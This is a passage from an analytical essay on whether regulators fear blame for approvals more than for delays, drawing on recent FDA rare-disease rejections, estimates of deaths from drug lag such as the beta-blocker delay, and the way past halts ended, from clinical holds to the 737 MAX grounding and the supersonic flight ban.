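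If premise 1 always held, this would have been the safe choice. The victims were young and identifiable, and the cause was clear enough to act on. Instead, Prasad lost his job in July after antagonising biotech executives, patient groups and conservative allies of President Trump, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration's embattled FDA vaccine chief is leaving for the second time* (2026). He returned in less than two weeks. The agency and Sarepta agreed to withhold the therapy only from older children, who were more likely to be harmed. The omission-bias experiments help explain the backlash a little, because Prasad was taking away a treatment that families already had.

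But refusals of new products soon caused as much trouble. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen counted about 20 rejections or refusals of rare-disease drugs in the eight months to March 2026. Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, wanted consistent and rigorous standards, not leniency. He complained that the FDA had also approved wider use of an old drug, leucovorin, based on case reports and a literature review.

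In February 2026 Prasad refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna. The company publicised the refusal and promised a formal challenge, and within about a week the FDA agreed to review the vaccine if Moderna did another study. Then UniQure, a small company with a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, announced that the FDA wanted a new trial in which some patients would undergo sham brain surgery. The agency, unusually, held a press conference to defend itself, where an anonymous senior official called the existing study "stone cold negative". In early March Makary announced that Prasad would leave again, at the end of April.

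Prasad doesn't fit premise 3 well. He had lost his job once for being too strict, and he kept refusing after he returned. He seems to have resembled the official behind the cardiovascular gap, who refused drugs out of conviction. In both cases the refusals became less secure when the people above him changed their minds or came under pressure. An agency can respond to blame even if the official who made the decision doesn't.

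The FDA took longer to approve RP1, Replimune's melanoma therapy. It first rejected the therapy in July 2025, and 22 researchers who had worked on its trials published a letter asking the agency to reconsider. The agency rejected it again in April 2026, still objecting that the trial had no comparison group, as BioSpace's *Replimune’s advanced melanoma drug rebuffed by FDA for second time* reports. FDA staff remained unconvinced when an outside advisory panel met in July, but the panel voted 10 to 3 in favour after hearing from patients and their carers. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (2026) attributes the vote largely to the lack of other treatments, the severity of the disease and the fact that a randomised trial was already well under way. The FDA approved the therapy on 6 August.

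The panel's reasons weren't all emotional. A trial in progress should reveal whether the drug works, which limits the harm from a mistaken approval. Still, without the meeting, patients would not have had the chance to be seen and heard. Advisory meetings had become rare, and Prasad had avoided them because he thought the industry used them to manipulate public opinion. Whether or not he was right, avoiding them also kept the people harmed by delay out of sight.

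### A hearing on failures to approve

On 26 February 2026 Congress did what Schmidt said it had never done, when the Senate Special Committee on Aging held a hearing entitled "From Regulator to Roadblock: How FDA Bureaucracy Stifles Innovation". In the committee's *Chairman Rick Scott Addresses Regulatory Hurdles Delaying Rare Disease Treatments*, Scott, a Republican, blames some of the FDA's demands for data on an "overly cautious and rigid approach", which is close to the critics' argument. The committee's senior Democrat, Kirsten Gillibrand, made similar complaints.

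Much of the testimony was about specific drugs. Jeremy Schmahmann, a Harvard neurologist, described the rejection of troriluzole, a drug for an inherited disease that gradually destroys movement and speech. He said that about 300 patients who were stable on it would have to stop taking it, and that the new trial the FDA wanted would take five to eight years. Fierce Biotech's *'Like talking to a brick wall'* quotes him calling the agency's approach "death by technicality". But the drug had failed an earlier late-stage trial, and the company's later case relied on comparing treated patients with people outside the trial. The FDA objected to weaknesses in that kind of evidence. The hearing showed that delay could now bring officials political trouble, but it could not show that these refusals were mistakes.

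Annie Kennedy of the EveryLife Foundation for Rare Diseases testified that the FDA had sent at least 23 rejection letters for rare-disease therapies since the start of 2025. In March, Senator Ron Johnson announced his own investigation and asked for the letters, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Senator Investigates FDA Over Rare-Disease Drug Denials* (2026). Attacks on approvals also continued. In May, the subcommittee Johnson chairs held a hearing on a more traditional subject, whether health officials had ignored signs of harm from COVID-19 vaccines, according to his office's *Sen. Johnson Holds Hearing on Biden Health Officials’ Failure to Detect COVID-19* (2026).

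### Why the commissioner left

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary resigned on 12 May 2026. Blame for the drug rejections had weakened him, but news reports suggest that it was not the immediate cause. *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (Jewett, 2026) reports that biotech executives and investors had complained to the White House as Makary defended the rejections on television. *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief* (Perrone and Kim, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that he had seemed likely to survive that campaign. Then anti-abortion campaigners accused him of dragging out a safety review of mifepristone, an abortion pill that had been on the market for 25 years, and vaping companies told Trump that he was blocking their products.

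Four people familiar with the matter told Jewett that Makary finally left over the decision to authorise fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, which he opposed because they appeal to young people. In November he publicly accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). He obviously benefits from this account, but it matches the reports from May.

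The vaping dispute was also about a refusal, so Makary lost his post as commissioner largely for saying no. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusing is always the safe choice for a regulator. The case is less encouraging for patients, because the refusal concerned a consumer product backed by a rich industry. In the mifepristone dispute, critics instead blamed him for being slow to act against a drug already on sale.

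Rare-disease companies got some of what they wanted in October, when the agency produced a new plan for reviewing their drugs. One analyst thought the plan would leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). It is uncertain whether critics' pressure on Makary and Prasad caused the change.

### Who is able to complain

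In these cases, unlike in the cardiovascular gap, the people who lost by a refusal knew it and could organise. This is easier with rare diseases, because families know the diagnosis and often run foundations, and a company may have only one product to fight for. When the Senate committee met in February, advocates were already in Washington for Rare Disease Day on the Hill. Some of the patients had also taken the drug. Doctors who had treated people in the RP1 trial could say they had seen it work, as one does in Scientific American's *Why the FDA rejected a ‘breakthrough’ melanoma drug*.

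A regulator that wrongly delays a product can be blamed immediately, even when nobody can identify the victims, if somebody powerful shares their interest in approval. When the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, the people whose lives it would save could not protest, because nobody knew who they were. Moderna protested instead, because it also stood to lose.

Strong pressure of this kind can push the bar too low. In the earlier example, where an approval error did ten times as much damage as a delay error, society's bar was 0.909. Suppose an official feels 0.9 of the loss from a delay error, because patients are protesting, and only 0.3 of the loss from an approval error. The official's bar is then 30/(30 + 9), or about 0.77. Since protests are little evidence that a drug works, the official would approve products that society would do better to refuse.

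Premise 2 remains strongest for drugs that companies never developed, which Peltzman tried to tell Nelson about. There is no rejection letter for a senator to request, no patient has taken the drug and got better, and the companies have already moved their money elsewhere.

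## Counting deaths caused by delayed drugs

Drugs that no company ever developed leave almost nothing to count. Delayed drugs are easier, because another country may have used them for years, and its experience shows roughly what they do and when Americans could have had them. The basic estimate is

deaths from delay = deaths prevented per patient each year × patients who would take the drug × years of avoidable delay − deaths avoided by waiting

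The last term covers people the drug would have killed before anyone discovered the danger. Critics of the FDA often leave it out.

One example is misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. Some countries had it as early as 1985, but the FDA did not approve it until December 1988. Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute used the FDA's own estimates to calculate that the drug would have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives a year. Econlib (2017), an economics website, multiplies this by the length of the delay and attributes more than 20,000 and perhaps 50,000 deaths to it. This calculation does not account for side effects, and it assumes that Americans would have used the drug widely from the start.

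Some versions of the argument don't account for how well the drug works. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* points out that 25,000 Americans died of kidney cancer in the three and a half years the FDA took to approve interleukin-2. That figure includes everyone the disease killed, but the drug could have saved only the patients it worked for.

### The beta-blockers

Critics most often cite beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The first, propranolol, reached American patients in 1968, three years after British ones, and the FDA initially approved it only for relatively minor uses. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, date its approval for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) to 1973. It still lacked approval for high blood pressure when their book came out in 1975. Large American trials of every other beta-blocker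 stopped for a time because the drugs were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse.

The large death estimates concern another use of beta-blockers, preventing second heart attacks. In November 1981 the FDA approved the beta-blocker timolol for this purpose, seven months after a published study had shown that it worked. The agency estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, calculated that 4,000 to 5,800 people had therefore died during those seven months. He then counted from 1974, when, in Wardell's view, there was already clinical evidence that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks, and got 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

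The second total is twelve times the first, and the whole difference comes from a judgment about when the evidence was good enough. A third possible date is September 1975, when *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* reported a trial of practolol, another beta-blocker, in 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks. Patients did better on the drug, and the researchers thought their findings probably applied to similar drugs. But they had to stop the trial early because of reports that practolol was causing serious reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. After that, it was reasonable to want a separate trial of timolol.

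Practolol also shows why the last term of the formula matters. Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year, according to an FDAReview passage reposted under the title *haven't read this yet but it promises to be interesting*. British doctors discovered its side effects only after patients had taken it for a combined 250,000 years. Gieringer lists about 1,000 British injury claims, 100 of them severe. If Wardell's estimate was right, the lives saved would probably have outnumbered the serious injuries, but the total still has to subtract the injuries. The FDA never refused practolol, because nobody applied to sell it in the United States.

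Uptake also matters. Propranolol was on sale throughout, and doctors could legally have prescribed it after heart attacks, but Gieringer notes that they were usually reluctant to use a drug for an unapproved purpose. Many were still reluctant to prescribe beta-blockers to heart attack patients long after the FDA had approved that use. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* reports that Stephen Gottlieb and colleagues studied the records of more than 200,000 heart attack patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Only 34 per cent had left hospital with a beta-blocker prescription, according to *Beta blockers*, an article for clinicians. In 2000 researchers were still projecting that wider prescribing would save thousands of lives, according to UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives*.

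Suppose the FDA's annual figure assumed that every suitable patient took timolol. The total then depends on the starting date and on uptake roughly like this:

| Delay counted | Every suitable patient takes it | 34 per cent take it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, from the timolol study | 4,000–5,800 deaths | 1,300–2,000 deaths |
| 6 years, from the practolol trial | 39,000–60,000 deaths | 13,000–20,000 deaths |
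| 7 years, from Wardell's date | 45,000–70,000 deaths | 15,000–24,000 deaths |

The right-hand column is probably too low, because Gottlieb's patients included many whose other illnesses made doctors wary of beta-blockers. Even if doctors are slow to adopt a drug, approving it a year later loses a full year's benefit at whatever level of use it finally reaches, provided the delay pushes the whole pattern of adoption back by a year. The loss is smaller only if use never reaches the level assumed, or if use depends on something other than approval.

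The Cato handbook quotes a higher estimate by Louis Lasagna, Wardell's co-author, that the seven-year delay caused 119,000 deaths. That is exactly seven times 17,000, the most lives a year that the FDA said the drug might save, according to The Daily Signal. So the estimates for one class of drug and one use range from about 1,300 deaths, already a serious loss for seven months of review, to 119,000.

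These deaths received some public attention at the time. On 2 November 1981 the Wall Street Journal ran an editorial titled "100,000 Killed", and the FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hayes, wrote to the paper in reply. The agency announced timolol's approval that month, but the editorial can hardly have been the main reason, since reviewing a drug takes much longer than a few weeks.

### Britain and the United States compared

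Wardell's comparison of Britain and the United States supplied many of the dates that such estimates need. He assumed that the two countries had regulated drugs much more similarly before 1962 than afterwards. For the years 1962 to 1971, Wardell and Lasagna added up how many years earlier each country had the drugs that both eventually sold, and Britain's total was double the American one. Britain also had nearly four times as many drugs that the other country lacked. Cromolyn sodium, which helps to prevent asthma attacks, reached American patients five and a half years after British ones, and the United States was the fifty-sixth country to get it. The gap was clearest for heart, lung and stomach drugs and for diuretics, while neither country had a clear lead in cancer drugs.

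More drugs are no advantage if they are useless or dangerous, so Wardell and Lasagna also looked for harm. They found that the few drugs Britain had sold and later withdrawn or restricted had injured a small number of people. They also examined reports from New Zealand, which introduced drugs at about Britain's pace and whose doctors reported bad reactions more often than doctors in any other country in an international monitoring project. Over four years there were 93 reports of deaths, of which only 6.5 per cent involved a new drug where no older drug could explain the death.

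This is fairly good evidence that Britain's speed had not caused great harm, but doctors can report only the reactions they recognise. When Wardell and Lasagna surveyed specialists in Rochester, New York, all nineteen who said they knew practolol's properties wanted to be able to prescribe it. The results of the heart attack trial that practolol's side effects had cut short appeared in the same year as the book. Wardell and Lasagna accepted that delay protects against hazards that other countries discover first, but they thought it did too much harm to justify that protection.

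Wardell and Lasagna were also more careful about uptake than many who cite them. Britain had a safer kind of sleeping pill, a benzodiazepine, for five years before the FDA approved one for that use. They estimated from two years of official statistics that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills over those five years. But even in New Zealand, where the authorities encouraged doctors to switch, the new drug made up only a third of prescriptions for sleeping pills. Wardell and Lasagna therefore counted only a third of the deaths, about 1,200, as preventable.

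Of the new drugs that both countries introduced between January 1972 and June 1974, twelve reached Britain first and seven reached the United States first. Another 26 were on sale only in Britain and ten only in the United States. Britain had lost its lead in antibacterial drugs. Wardell told the Senate in September 1974 that the FDA had "improved markedly", but by 1979 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* that the problem had become "even more acute" since the 1960s.

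### Peltzman's estimate and the FDA's reply

Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law measured its effects mainly in dollars. He estimated how much the law saved by keeping useless drugs off the market by working out how much people had wasted on them before it passed. He reasoned that if false claims had misled doctors, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned the truth. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated demand soon after new drugs were introduced and again four years later, and found little difference. Peltzman therefore put the saving at only about $100 million a year.

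The losses he found were larger. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the law had cut the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active substance) from 41 a year to 16. Peltzman valued the loss from having fewer drugs, and less information about them, at $300 million to $400 million a year. He added about $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition and so cost more. The net effect on consumers was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

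Peltzman's estimate of the saving holds only if doctors learn from experience which drugs are useless. Seidman argues that they generally can't, because finding out takes large controlled trials. A worthless drug could therefore keep its sales and look like a good one in Peltzman's figures. Gieringer also objects that the slowdown in new drugs began some months before the law took effect and happened in other countries too. This objection seems weaker, because the number of new American drugs also fell by 54 per cent relative to the British number.

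At Senator Nelson's hearings in 1973, the FDA made the first of these objections to Peltzman's timing, but it mostly objected to doing such a calculation at all. One official protested that he could not put a dollar value on the harm to a baby with missing limbs. That is a fair objection to using dollars, but not to comparing the deaths a policy causes with the deaths it prevents. The FDA saw no point in that comparison either, because it denied that its rules had kept any valuable drug from Americans. It counted only drugs "known to be safe and effective", a nearly circular test under which no drug awaiting approval could count as a loss.

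Nelson's challenge also excluded any drug for which Americans had a "viable alternative". Peltzman mentioned practolol and another beta-blocker, oxprenolol, but Americans already had propranolol. Seidman points out that some patients with asthma or heart failure could not take propranolol and might have tolerated the other two. Practolol was a poor example in hindsight because it was later found to have serious side effects, which nobody at the hearing knew about.

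In September 1974, Crout, the FDA's director of drugs, conceded that some drugs unavailable in the United States offered modest gains. He also withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans could get treatment as good as anywhere in the world. He said any lag in important drugs was "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws", but he still opposed repealing the 1962 amendments.

So evidence about delay can lead an agency to admit to it publicly, but it is less clear how far the evidence changed what the FDA did. Its managers had begun removing bottlenecks in 1970, before Wardell published his comparison, and Seidman could not tell whether they were responding to Wardell, to the industry or to their own opinions. Crout's admission was also fairly safe, because it placed the responsibility on Congress. Mulligan reports that the president's annual economic report for 1975 cited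 Peltzman's work as evidence of the costs of existing laws.

### Estimates for all drugs together

Gieringer tried to count the deaths from delay across all drugs. He started with the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 from diseases that drugs had helped to control, and asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of it the drugs explained. He then assumed that approving every drug a year later would have postponed all of this benefit by a year, at a cost of 37,000 to 76,000 lives a decade. Reported approval times for important drugs averaged between 8 and 19 months, which gave him a final range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade. (The lowest figure leaves out tuberculosis, because the main advances in treating it came before 1950.)

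For the other side of the comparison, he listed the world's major drug disasters from 1950 to 1980. He estimated that if Americans had suffered at the same rate as people in other developed countries, the United States would have had about 5,000 more deaths and disabling injuries a decade, or 10,000 at worst.

Gieringer called his figures rough. High blood pressure and stroke account for about three-quarters of the lives in his calculation, but by his account, doctors made little use of blood pressure drugs until public education campaigns began more than a decade after the first approvals. Approving those drugs a year earlier might therefore have saved few lives, although he suggests that the FDA's limits on labelling and advertising partly caused the slow uptake. In addition, most of the drugs behind his total came out before 1962, when approval was quick.

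He also treats the entire review as avoidable, although a regulator needs some time to read an application. That probably matters less, because a government audit had found four out of five foreign regulators to be 6 to 18 months faster than the FDA. He also leaves out non-fatal illness and drugs that never reached the market, which lowers his total.

Others have used his work less carefully. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a copy of a page from FDAReview, cites him for a loss "in the hundreds of thousands" from delay alone. His rates imply between about 48,000 and 276,000 deaths over the 23 years from 1962 to 1985, so the claim relies on the upper part of his range. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay, uses the argument to oppose requiring approval for AI models. It gives a toll in the tens of thousands per decade, then suggests that the cumulative number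 is far higher. It also dates propranolol's approval for angina to 1978, five years later than Wardell and Lasagna do.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, compared the agency with its own past instead of with other countries. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and in return set it targets for reviewing applications faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (a life-year is one more year of life for one person). Their extreme upper bound for the harm from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 life-years, so the gain was more than three times the loss even on the least favourable figures.

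If each person saved gained ten years, the benefit would be 18,000 to 31,000 lives. Philipson and colleagues calculated the life-years from an economic gain, not from a count of deaths. According to NBER's summary of their study, *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, the data were approval dates, withdrawal dates and sales. Sales are a doubtful measure of health, as they were in Peltzman's study. The upper bound also leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

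### Whether the drug lag still exists

Most of the evidence that Americans wait longer for new drugs is old. Econlib describes a Tufts University study of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986, which found that 72 per cent had been available abroad first, by an average of five and a half years. FDAReview's statement that Europeans typically get drugs years sooner relies on figures from the 1990s. By the 2010s the FDA was generally reviewing new drugs faster than the European Medicines Agency, so the old comparisons don't show that Americans today usually wait for drugs that Europeans already have.

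Approving drugs faster than other regulators does not show that the FDA is fast enough, because all of them might be too slow. Average approval times also leave out rejected drugs, so they would not reflect the harm from the recent rejections of rare-disease drugs if those were mistakes. Generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies can sell once a patent expires, have had much longer waits. Mulligan reports that a typical generic application took 42 months in 2015, although the law required a decision within 180 days. Generic approvals then rose from 54 a month in 2015–17 to 73 a month in 2017–19. Patients can usually buy the original drug in the meantime, so the main harm from this delay is higher prices.

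If the FDA approves a drug first, its critics also lose the comparison that made the beta-blocker estimates possible. British experience showed when a drug could have been on sale, how doctors used it and, with practolol, what harm it did. If no other country approved the drug sooner, a trial may still show how well it works, but the date when it should have been available is a matter of opinion. Anyone estimating the deaths from delay has to guess how widely doctors would have used the drug, and can't subtract side effects that nobody has yet discovered.

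These problems are worse for estimates covering all drugs. Timolol had a trial, an approval date and an official estimate of lives saved, so a sceptic can change one assumption and see how the result changes. Gieringer had to apply the same delay to drugs with very different histories, and any mistake about that delay affects the whole total. Adding up the published estimates for single drugs would not solve this, because critics tend to pick drugs that turned out to save many lives, and few people would calculate the effect of delaying a drug that proved useless. The death estimates also omit drugs that companies abandoned or never tried to develop, though these could be the largest loss.

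## How past bans and pauses ended, or did not

Estimates of deaths from slow drug approval depend on a guess about when a drug should have arrived. A halt is easier to study because it was publicly announced and anyone can check whether the people with the power to end it did so. If blame asymmetry were strong enough to support the last step of the argument, experts with the power to end a halt would rarely do so.

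### Holds on drug trials

The FDA stops drug trials often enough for researchers to count how those stops end. A clinical hold is an order that suspends a trial or prevents one from starting. The reason might be a patient's death, an impure batch or a missing animal study. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* (an IND, or investigational new drug application, is a request to begin testing a drug on people), the head of the division reviewing the drug usually makes the decision. The agency sends the company a list of deficiencies. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to decide whether the answers are good enough, and it must give reasons if it keeps the hold, as older FDA guidance explains.

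In the year to September 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications to test a drug on people and put 125 of them, about 9 per cent, on hold. It lifted 64 of those holds within a year. Those 64 holds lasted a median of 111 days, and the longest lasted 341.

The other 61 are harder to interpret. The FDA doesn't lift a hold until the company answers, and a company that has run out of money or lost faith in its drug may never answer. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* covers 298 trials that their own sponsors suspended without a regulator's order. Only 8.8 per cent of them later went ahead. Still, some of the 61 may have been real refusals. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, said in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that the agency can ask four or five rounds of questions and that "some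 trials never go off clinical hold".

Companies with shareholders have more reason to persist after a hold. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that became public between 2020 and 2022, the FDA had lifted about 80 per cent by the end of the study period, after an average of 6.2 months. The most common trigger was an injury or death in the trial, which should make an official who feared blame most reluctant to let the trial continue. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) gives the same average for 94 holds on all kinds of drugs. But only publicly traded companies have to disclose a hold, so both samples leave out most universities and private firms.

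Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, looked at 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs. Holds the FDA imposed because a drug seemed toxic took a median of 74 days to resolve, compared with 108 days for holds over manufacturing problems. If fear of blame were slowing the FDA down, we would expect the toxicity holds to last longer, since a second poisoning would look much worse than a second bad batch. But there were only seven manufacturing holds, and a factory may take longer to fix than a dosing plan.

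A company knows when an FDA hold has harmed it. Snyder and colleagues found that small and medium-sized companies lost a median of 15 per cent of their market value after a toxicity hold. Regenxbio sued the FDA in November 2019 over holds on its eye treatment, and the agency lifted them two months later. In March 2023 two members of Congress complained that the FDA's biologics centre was imposing holds where a conversation might have been enough. According to Pink Sheet, the number of holds on cell and gene therapies had already fallen from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022.

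By contrast, holds on ordinary drugs rose from 234 in 2018 to 380 in 2022. A Wall Street Journal count, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, puts the total at 747 for most of 2022, and it is unclear why the totals differ. On either count, the FDA seems to have become more willing to stop trials of ordinary drugs, which may be a sign of caution. The totals don't show whether it also became slower to lift the holds.

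All this counts against the idea that officials who have stopped something won't let it restart. But a clinical hold covers only one drug, a company is usually pressing to end it, and the FDA can reimpose it the next day if something goes wrong.

### Seven larger halts

Larger halts are too few and too different to count in the same way. The table lists seven of them alongside the clinical holds. It also mentions the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research.

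| Halt | Who could end it | What had to happen first | Deadline | Who lost by waiting | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical holds | Head of an FDA review division | The company answers each deficiency | 30 days from a complete answer | The company, and patients if the drug works | Median of 111 days, among those lifted within a year |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists, then the NIH | Agreement on precautions | None | The scientists | About 2 years |
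| US funding for some gain-of-function virus research, 2014 | The White House and the NIH | A new way of reviewing projects | None | Virologists | 3 years 2 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | The FAA | New software, rewiring and pilot training | None | Boeing and the airlines | 20 months |
| Johnson & Johnson's covid-19 vaccine, 2021 | The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | A review of blood-clot cases | None | People waiting for a vaccine | 10 days |
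| Silicone breast implants, 1992 | The FDA | Proof of safety from the makers | None | The makers, and women who wanted the implants | 14 years 7 months |
| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | The government, then parliament | A safety review | 3 months | Power companies and their customers | Permanent |
| Supersonic flight over US land, 1973 | The FAA, or Congress by law | No fixed test until a 2026 proposal | None until 2025 | Aircraft makers and would-be passengers | 53 years, and still in force in August 2026 |

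These seven are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so the share that ended is not evidence of how often halts end in general. People remember halts that were dramatic or extremely long, and nobody has a list of the rest. The cases can still show whether experts ever lift a halt when they have good reason to fear blame.

### The 737 MAX and the covid vaccine

The 737 MAX is probably the hardest case for the critics to explain. The FAA had approved the airliner with software that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. The agency grounded the plane in March 2019, later than most other regulators. In a September 2020 report, a US House committee blamed the FAA for weak oversight. Its officials had already taken the blame for wrongly approving the plane once, and a third crash would have been ruinous for them. They still lifted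 the grounding in November 2020, after the agency's head, Steve Dickson, had flown the plane himself.

Some evidence counts against regulatory capture as the explanation for the MAX's return, even though the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Dickson told Boeing in December 2019 that its timetable for a return was unrealistic, and the plane stayed on the ground for another eleven months. The European regulator, whose home manufacturer is Boeing's main rival, also let the MAX fly again, in January 2021. It helped that investigators knew what had failed, so Boeing could change the software and regulators could test whether the change worked.

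The FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the vaccine pause on 13 April 2021, after six women out of nearly seven million people vaccinated had developed a rare kind of blood clot. The CDC's outside advisers met the next day and put off a decision because they wanted more data, as the critics would expect.

The advisers met again on 23 April. By then they knew of 15 clotting cases, and CDC staff had estimated that resuming vaccination for all adults would prevent roughly 600 to 1,400 deaths from covid-19 over six months and cause about 26 more clotting cases. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume, and the two agencies ended the pause that day. Nobody could have named the people who would die because of a longer pause, but the advisers had an estimate of how many there would be when they voted. That estimate was easier to make than it would be for most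 products because covid-19 was already killing hundreds of Americans a day.

### Two pauses in biology

In 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to join a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The NIH turned this agreement into formal guidelines in June 1976 and later relaxed them.

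The people who could end this halt were also the ones who lost by it, so it is poor evidence about how an independent panel would act. A smaller halt that followed is better evidence. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of residents to advise it. The members included a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, and none of them had a career in the field to protect. They spent months hearing from scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, although nobody had yet shown that the experiments were harmless.

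The pause on gain-of-function research took longer to end. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch. An expert advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, but the government did not adopt a new review process until December 2017, when the NIH lifted the pause. It is hard to attribute the last 19 months to missing evidence, because the board had finished its work. Fear of blame could explain the delay, or several departments could simply have been slow to agree on a policy during a change of president.

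In hindsight, officials had some reason to be afraid. After covid-19, members of Congress attacked the NIH's leaders for having funded virus research in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research again while they wrote a new policy.

### Silicone breast implants

The implant case looks much more like what the critics describe. In April 1992 the FDA restricted silicone implants to women having reconstructive surgery, for instance after cancer, and to clinical studies. The makers had not proved that the implants were safe, and many women believed that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the research and found no good evidence that implants caused such diseases. British surgeons had kept using silicone implants throughout the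 US restrictions. The FDA nevertheless waited seven years after the review, until November 2006, to let the implants back on the general market.

In October 2003, the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 6 to approve Inamed's silicone breast implants. Three months later, the agency turned the company down and asked for more data on how often the implants broke and what happened when they did. An official afraid of blame might well do this, because thousands of women had already said implants hurt them, and some testified at the hearings. Women who wanted silicone implants for cosmetic reasons could get saline ones instead, and few were likely to go to Washington to complain.

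However, the Institute of Medicine had answered a different question from the one the FDA was asking. It too had found that ruptures and repeat operations were common. Inamed did not apply for approval until late 2002, so the FDA had no application from the company to approve for the first ten years of the restriction. The agency spent about four of the fourteen and a half years deciding. The makers may have delayed applying because they expected a refusal, or because lawsuits had nearly destroyed the business. One maker, Dow Corning, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

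The FDA approved silicone implants on condition that the makers follow tens of thousands of women for ten years. In 2011 it warned of a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, which doctors later connected mainly with textured implants. The 14-year restriction did not uncover this risk, and saline implants carry it too, so the cancer is a weak argument for the delay. But it does show that the experts who wanted longer studies had reason to worry.

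### Supersonic flight over land

The FAA, an expert agency, imposed and kept the longest halt in the table, the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States. Aircraft flying faster than sound make shock waves that people below hear as a boom. In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of these booms by having jets fly supersonically over Oklahoma City for months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to repeal the ban, the aim in 1973 was to protect people from booms, not to prohibit speed as such. But researchers could not say what level of boom was acceptable, so the FAA allowed none, except on flights it specially authorised.

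That left aircraft makers with no standard to meet. Between 1986 and 1994, the FAA asked for information on supersonic aircraft, proposed a rule on their take-off and landing noise, and then withdrew it because it wanted more research. The rule would not have lifted the ban. In 2018 Congress told the agency to take the lead on supersonic policy. The FAA responded by simplifying applications for special permission and proposing new take-off and landing standards.

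The push to end the ban came from politicians. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it by 3 December. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The House had passed a bill in March that would force the change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. Public comments closed on 17 August, and the ban was still in force a week later, when DLA Piper (2026) described the rule as pending. AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) reports that the FAA aims to finish the rule by mid-2027, along with the take-off and landing standards that new aircraft also need.

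The proposed rule would let an aircraft exceed the speed of sound if the pressure of its boom at the ground stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, so people below should hear no ordinary boom. Pilots can meet this limit at the right height and speed because, under some conditions, the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground. The rule lets the FAA avoid deciding how loud a boom the public should have to accept, which it still hasn't settled after 53 years. The FAA has also stopped waiting for an international standard, which Greenberg Traurig says is unlikely before about 2031.

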